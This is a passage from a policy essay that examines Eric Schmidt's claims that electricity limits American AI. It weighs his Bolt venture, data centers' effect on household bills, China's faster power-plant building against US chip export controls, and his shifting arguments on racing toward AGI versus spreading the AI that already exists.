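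Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* accepts that users would find AI slower and less reliable on the hottest days, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile. Companies may be readier for it than they used to be. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to run 99 percent of the time, without backup generators, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. A 22-hour cut would fit within that, although the grid's worst hours may also be the company's busiest. Some utilities already offer connections they can interrupt when the grid is strained. The estimate is also a national total, and a particular site may still lack the power line or transformer it needs.

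### Bolt and household bills

Schmidt founded an on-site power company, Bolt, with investors Todd Meister and Allan Tessler, according to *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026). Bolt plans to offer technology companies land, power and water in one package in West Texas. Its partner, Texas Pacific Land, owns 882,000 acres there, has invested $50 million, and holds the right of first refusal to supply the water. The first campus would start on natural gas and grow to 1 GW. Later campuses would add wind, solar, batteries and eventually nuclear power, up to a total of 10 GW.

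These are still plans. In January 2026 Bolt was looking for its first large customer, and its partner's chief executive hoped to break ground "within the next couple of years". Bolt had raised $150 million, but the first gigawatt of generation alone would cost more than thirty times that, based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt.

Schmidt told Blum that energy is "the main constraint in scaling AI" and that Bolt exists to address it. Bolt's land and power become more valuable as more customers and investors believe this. His March op-ed promotes sites like Bolt's but names the company only in the caption under his photograph. He had been warning about electricity since 2024, so a wish to promote Bolt probably doesn't explain his whole argument. His stake in Bolt is a better reason to doubt his more recent claims, such as that companies with on-site power "will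 scale fastest". His remedy also weakens his warning, because if companies can power themselves as readily as the op-ed suggests, the grid's failings need not hold back American AI.

The op-ed's argument is mainly about household bills. Schmidt wrote that regulators approved $11.6 billion in rate increases in 2025 and that data centers can already raise prices by up to 25 percent in areas where they cluster. Other evidence is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky cites, linked growing demand to lower average prices at the state level, because more customers shared the cost of existing lines. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have high concentrations of data centers, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. That may be changing, since wholesale prices in PJM's region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter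 of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers.

ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that data centers need not raise bills and that policymakers should make it easier for every kind of project to connect. PJM's slow connection queue supports that view. Its electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure future capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress reports that the cost would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in the queue had been running. On-site power protects households only when the plant is new, because a data center that takes over an existing plant's output leaves less for everyone else.

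According to Schmidt, OpenAI has responded by pledging to pay its own way so that its operations do not raise electricity prices, and Anthropic has committed to cover all the grid upgrades its facilities require. Anthropic's promise is easier to check, because utilities bill for upgrades, whereas nobody can observe what prices would have been without OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a position close to Schmidt's on supply. According to Works in Progress, he testified that the energy available will limit how much AI there can be. Anthropic is acting on a similar judgment, with more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation planned for its main Texas campus.

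Anger over bills could slow construction. When Schmidt wrote in March 2026, at least six states were considering moratoriums on new data centers, and Denver's mayor had already imposed a pause. He expects on-site power to remove the main grievance behind these measures. But a general moratorium would also stop data centers that have their own power plants.

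## China's advantage in power and the argument for using AI over racing to AGI

Schmidt's warning depends on a comparison with China. China builds power plants much faster than the United States, but American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. American companies can buy those chips but lack the electricity to run them.

### Power plants and chips

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. Solar made up 315 GW of that and wind 119 GW, according to official data reported in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its largest total since 2002, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). About 15 GW of that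 was batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar and wind within that | 434 GW | at most 33 GW |
| Net growth of fuel-burning plants in 2025 | about 85 GW | about 0.7 GW |
| Electricity per year | 10,368 TWh used in 2025 | about 4,300 TWh generated |
| Capacity in 2026 | 270 GW added by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the year |

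American developers will probably miss their plan for 2026. In mid-2025 they still expected to add 64 GW of capacity that year, but they finished 53 GW, according to EIA data. China is adding capacity more slowly than it did in 2025. Its total rose by about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, from 3,890 GW to 4,160 GW, according to official figures in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026). That is a third less than the 398 GW it added in the same months of 2025, as reported by CEEP-BIT, an energy policy center in Beijing. Chinese developers finish many projects in November and December, so the full-year drop may be smaller.

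Capacity figures overstate how much electricity new plants add, especially in China. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). S&P Global puts China's electricity use that year at 10,368 TWh, up 5 percent. These figures imply that 1 GW of Chinese wind or solar supplied about 0.16 GW on average, compared with about 0.46 GW for other kinds of plant. At that rate, the 434 GW of new wind and solar would supply about 70 GW on average.

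Capacity growth overstated the growth in electricity even more clearly in 2026. Capacity at the end of October was 10.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but the average plant had run for 2,406 hours since January, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025. Together, these changes work out to about 1.8 percent more electricity. China's statistics bureau reported the same 1.8 percent growth for the larger generators, according to a headline in Yicai (第一财经, 2026).

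China still leads after this discount. Its electricity use grew by about 490 TWh in 2025, nearly as much as Schmidt's 96 GW of new American data centers would use in a year at a load factor of 60 percent. China also added plants that can run at night. Its thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew 6 percent to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). In the United States, coal closures offset most of the growth in gas, and Electrek (2026) calculates that fossil and nuclear capacity together grew by less than 1 GW.

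Chinese AI laboratories cannot use that power without chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and scarce capital limit the laboratories' computing power, especially at startups. *Weekly: DeepSeek constrained by compute*, a chip newsletter from that spring, also called chips a key constraint on Chinese models.

Schmidt pressed two administrations for those controls. By May 2026 he thought the controls were losing their effect, according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), the transcript of a talk at an SCSP event. He said Chinese developers were using clever software to build models close to the best American ones on much weaker domestic chips. Weaker chips generally need more electricity for the same work, so plentiful power offsets part of the disadvantage, but it cannot make up for chips that China's factories cannot make.

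### Why Schmidt wants America to be first

Schmidt told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in April 2025 that his industry believed superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, could arrive within a decade. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He worried about a Chinese lead more than about Taiwan, because he thought it would change the global balance of power in ways nobody could predict or deal with.

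His opening statement did not explain why arriving first would bring a lasting advantage, but at a conference in March 2026 he described the usual reasoning, which he calls the San Francisco consensus (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). In this scenario, a company with a thousand AI researchers builds an AI agent that can do their work. It then runs as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million, and these improve AI faster than people can. If that happened, a country with more electricity could do more research, and a small lead might grow quickly.

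Believers in San Francisco expected this within two or three years, but Schmidt said "we don't have the science for that yet". Self-improvement had worked only in limited laboratory demonstrations, and researchers disagreed on how to go further.

A month before the House hearing, Schmidt published a paper with Alexandr Wang, who later testified beside him, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They argued against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a government crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025), they feared that such a program would backfire and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead.

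The paper and the testimony can both be right, since a country may want its companies to lead without wanting a crash program. But they are in tension, because a rival that sees superintelligence as enough of a threat to justify deterrence will hardly be reassured when Americans tell their legislature that the United States must have it first.

Ryan Hass, the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, observed in 2026 that the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race to explain its drive for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, says the consequences of AGI for the rivalry between the US and China have had less rigorous study. The paper takes no position on when AGI will arrive.

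### The op-eds with Selina Xu

Less than a month after the hearing, Schmidt gave another account of how countries win in a New York Times op-ed with Selina Xu, who studies AI in China: "those who adopt and diffuse a technology the fastest win". In *DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead* (Schmidt and Xu, 2025), they judged China equal to or ahead of the United States in a variety of technologies, including the most advanced AI, and better at manufacturing and selling them.

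Much of their evidence came from outside AI. Xiaomi, once known for imitating the iPhone, delivered 135,000 electric cars in 2024, while Apple spent $10 billion over a decade trying to build one and gave up. In 2023 China installed more industrial robots than all other countries combined. Schmidt recalled that China's leaders did not seem to grasp how powerful AI was when he and Kissinger met them in July 2023. When Xu returned 19 months later, dinner guests were talking about DeepSeek. These examples show that China can turn inventions into products quickly, though success with cars does not establish a lead in AI.

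The second op-ed, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* (Schmidt and Xu, 2025), was published on 19 August 2025 and aimed at American AI companies. Schmidt and Xu argued that nobody knows how soon AGI will come and that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond our own. They cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to produce a breakthrough. They also reported concern that the gains from larger models and more data might falter.

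Companies were spending heavily to pursue AGI. Data centers could cost more than $100 billion, and Meta had offered some researchers signing bonuses above $100 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the cost of training a leading model to reach $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years. Schmidt and Xu feared that a country "solely fixated" on AGI would alienate its public and neglect uses of the AI it already had.

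They cited China as the counterexample. Chinese companies were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars, home appliances and WeChat, an app for messaging, payments and much else. Villages held competitions in which farmers improved AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark had become the country's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it could help with medical diagnosis. With its AI+ initiative, the government aimed to spread the technology through the whole economy.

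Schmidt and Xu thought this explained why the Chinese are more optimistic about AI, and described grandparents and children marveling at the exhibits at an AI conference. Visitors to an AI conference are a poor sample of the population, and people may use AI because they already like it, rather than the reverse.

They advised refining and applying existing models in science, education and health care, where they believed much of what people expect from AGI is already possible. They argued that useful products would win over the public and so encourage further use. They did not ask companies to stop improving their models, writing that "as the frontier advances, so should our uses of the technology".

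### Choice or necessity

Schmidt said more about China's reasons on the All-In podcast that September. He had assumed both countries were pursuing AGI on equal terms, but Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) quotes him as saying, "They're really doing something more different than I thought." Chip restrictions and thin capital markets had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, and its companies were applying AI to consumer apps and robots. They also released open weights, the files needed to run a model, so he expected other countries to adopt Chinese models more readily than American ones.

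Chang reports in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* that Schmidt told a Harvard audience in December that limited funding could leave China behind. The following May he said that money, not energy, was the real constraint on AI. That contradicts his main warning. Only two months earlier, he had said that electricity was America's constraint and that American financiers could raise $5 trillion over five years. If money is the main constraint, American capital markets may matter more than Chinese power plants. Schmidt thought China could probably raise similar sums but did not know whether it was doing so.

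The All-In explanation also changes the August argument, because if China concentrates on everyday uses because it can't get enough chips for AGI, more chips could change its strategy. Schmidt himself says the controls are weakening, which makes this a practical concern.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made a related objection in its reply to Schmidt and to the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had written a similar op-ed. CSET agreed that American companies concentrate too narrowly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. But it found that China had not reduced its state-backed work on AGI. China was pursuing AGI and practical uses together, and by more routes than the United States:

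- large models such as DeepSeek's;
- AI modeled on the brain;
- systems that connect brains and computers;
- "embodied" AI, which learns from machines acting in the physical world.

Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely path to an early form of AGI. Factory robots and cars are useful to their owners and also gather data on how the world responds to their actions. If those scientists are right, the everyday uses that Schmidt and Xu admired are also research toward AGI. CSET's evidence covers programs and scientists' opinions, so it shows that China wants AGI but not how much the country spends on it.

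Others agree with Schmidt and Xu that the two countries have placed different bets. In a 2026 report, JPMorganChase described the US as betting on the most capable systems and China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical products. Xu told the Center for Humane Technology that the idea of a shared race to AGI is a misconception. Chan likewise described China's AI Plus program as an effort to bring AI into manufacturing, medicine, education and government. This doesn't rule out CSET's account, because a government can put most of its effort into adoption and still want AGI.

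### Whether April and August agree

Schmidt's April 2025 testimony is hard to reconcile with the op-ed he and Xu published that August. In April he said superintelligence might be less than ten years away and asked Congress for the electricity to reach it before China. In August he and Xu wrote that nobody had a clear path to it and that China was far less concerned with it. If they were right, China was less likely to win that race than Schmidt had told Congress, and an emergency program to build power plants was somewhat less urgent.

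Schmidt came close to reconciling his warnings about power with his argument for using AI over racing to AGI in a December essay for Time, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025). He described several contests going on at once. The United States and China compete over AGI and adoption, and developers of open models compete with developers of closed ones. The European Union tries to lead through regulation, while the Gulf states spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Schmidt wrote that the greatest danger was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He argued that America had to compete on every front, and that it should remove the energy bottlenecks holding back its most advanced AI, train workers, make powerful models accessible to smaller businesses and regain its lead in open models.

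This position is coherent, since a country can both build better models and use them more widely. But it doesn't settle which should come first when power or money is short, and shortage was the subject of his testimony. A company with 1 GW to spare must still decide how to split it between training new models and serving customers.

Schmidt mentions electricity in the Time essay only in connection with the most advanced AI, but widespread use of AI needs it too. Training a large model takes a great deal of power for a limited period. Running the model takes power every time somebody uses it, and the amount depends on the task.

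WeChat has more than 1.3 billion monthly users, and an investor told Fortune (2026) that AI agents could soon be part of it. SCSP's 2024 calculation for AI agents implies about 4 watt-hours per query. At that rate, ten questions a day from every WeChat user would draw about 2 GW on average. If each user had an agent that handled 500 queries a day, the agents would draw an average of 108 GW, more than all the capacity Schmidt wanted to add for American data centers by 2030. Newer chips would lower both figures, but the agents would still use fifty times as much power as the chatbot questions.

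Using AI more widely would change where power is needed. Developers train the largest models on huge numbers of closely linked chips, which is one reason to plan sites of several gigawatts. They can run finished models at many smaller sites, and some on phones or in cars. Schmidt said in March 2026 that China relies more on these "edge" devices and less on central computing. Shifting work to them would reduce the pressure to build 10 GW campuses. But agents doing difficult work would still need data centers, so wider use of AI is unlikely to spare the United States the power shortage Schmidt warns about.

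### What has happened since

The adoption figures favor China, but they are limited evidence. In the Time essay, Schmidt cited a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 60 percent of Chinese employees said they used AI at least once a week, compared with 37 percent of Americans. Weekly use could mean writing one email or having an agent work all day, so the poll does not show which economy gains more. He also cited AI+'s goal, not yet achieved, of 90 percent integration across key sectors by 2030.

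Chinese models have moved closer to American ones. In May 2026, Schmidt said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, and that he now put the gap at about six months. That recollection does not match what he told Congress in April 2025, which was that China was "very close behind us" and that DeepSeek was level with some of the top models. In April 2026, Chan estimated the gap at several months or more. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. By December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model available for download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public.

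The narrowing gap supports Schmidt's fear of Chinese competition better than his explanation of it. China added far more power than the United States throughout this period and still did not take the lead, as one would expect if chips were holding it back.

AI's progress in mathematics bears on the August op-ed. Schmidt had told Congress in April 2025 that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as the top graduate students. By the fall of 2026, AI had gone well beyond that. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution OpenAI published to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*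 (2026).

These results do not amount to AGI, because mathematics has unusually clear tests of success that most work lacks. But they weaken the suggestion that progress was about to falter, and with it the argument that existing models could already deliver much of what people want from AGI. A country content with the models of August 2025 would have missed these proofs. The Navier–Stokes result also came from thousands of agents running for days, so advanced research can need a great deal of electricity even after a model has been trained.
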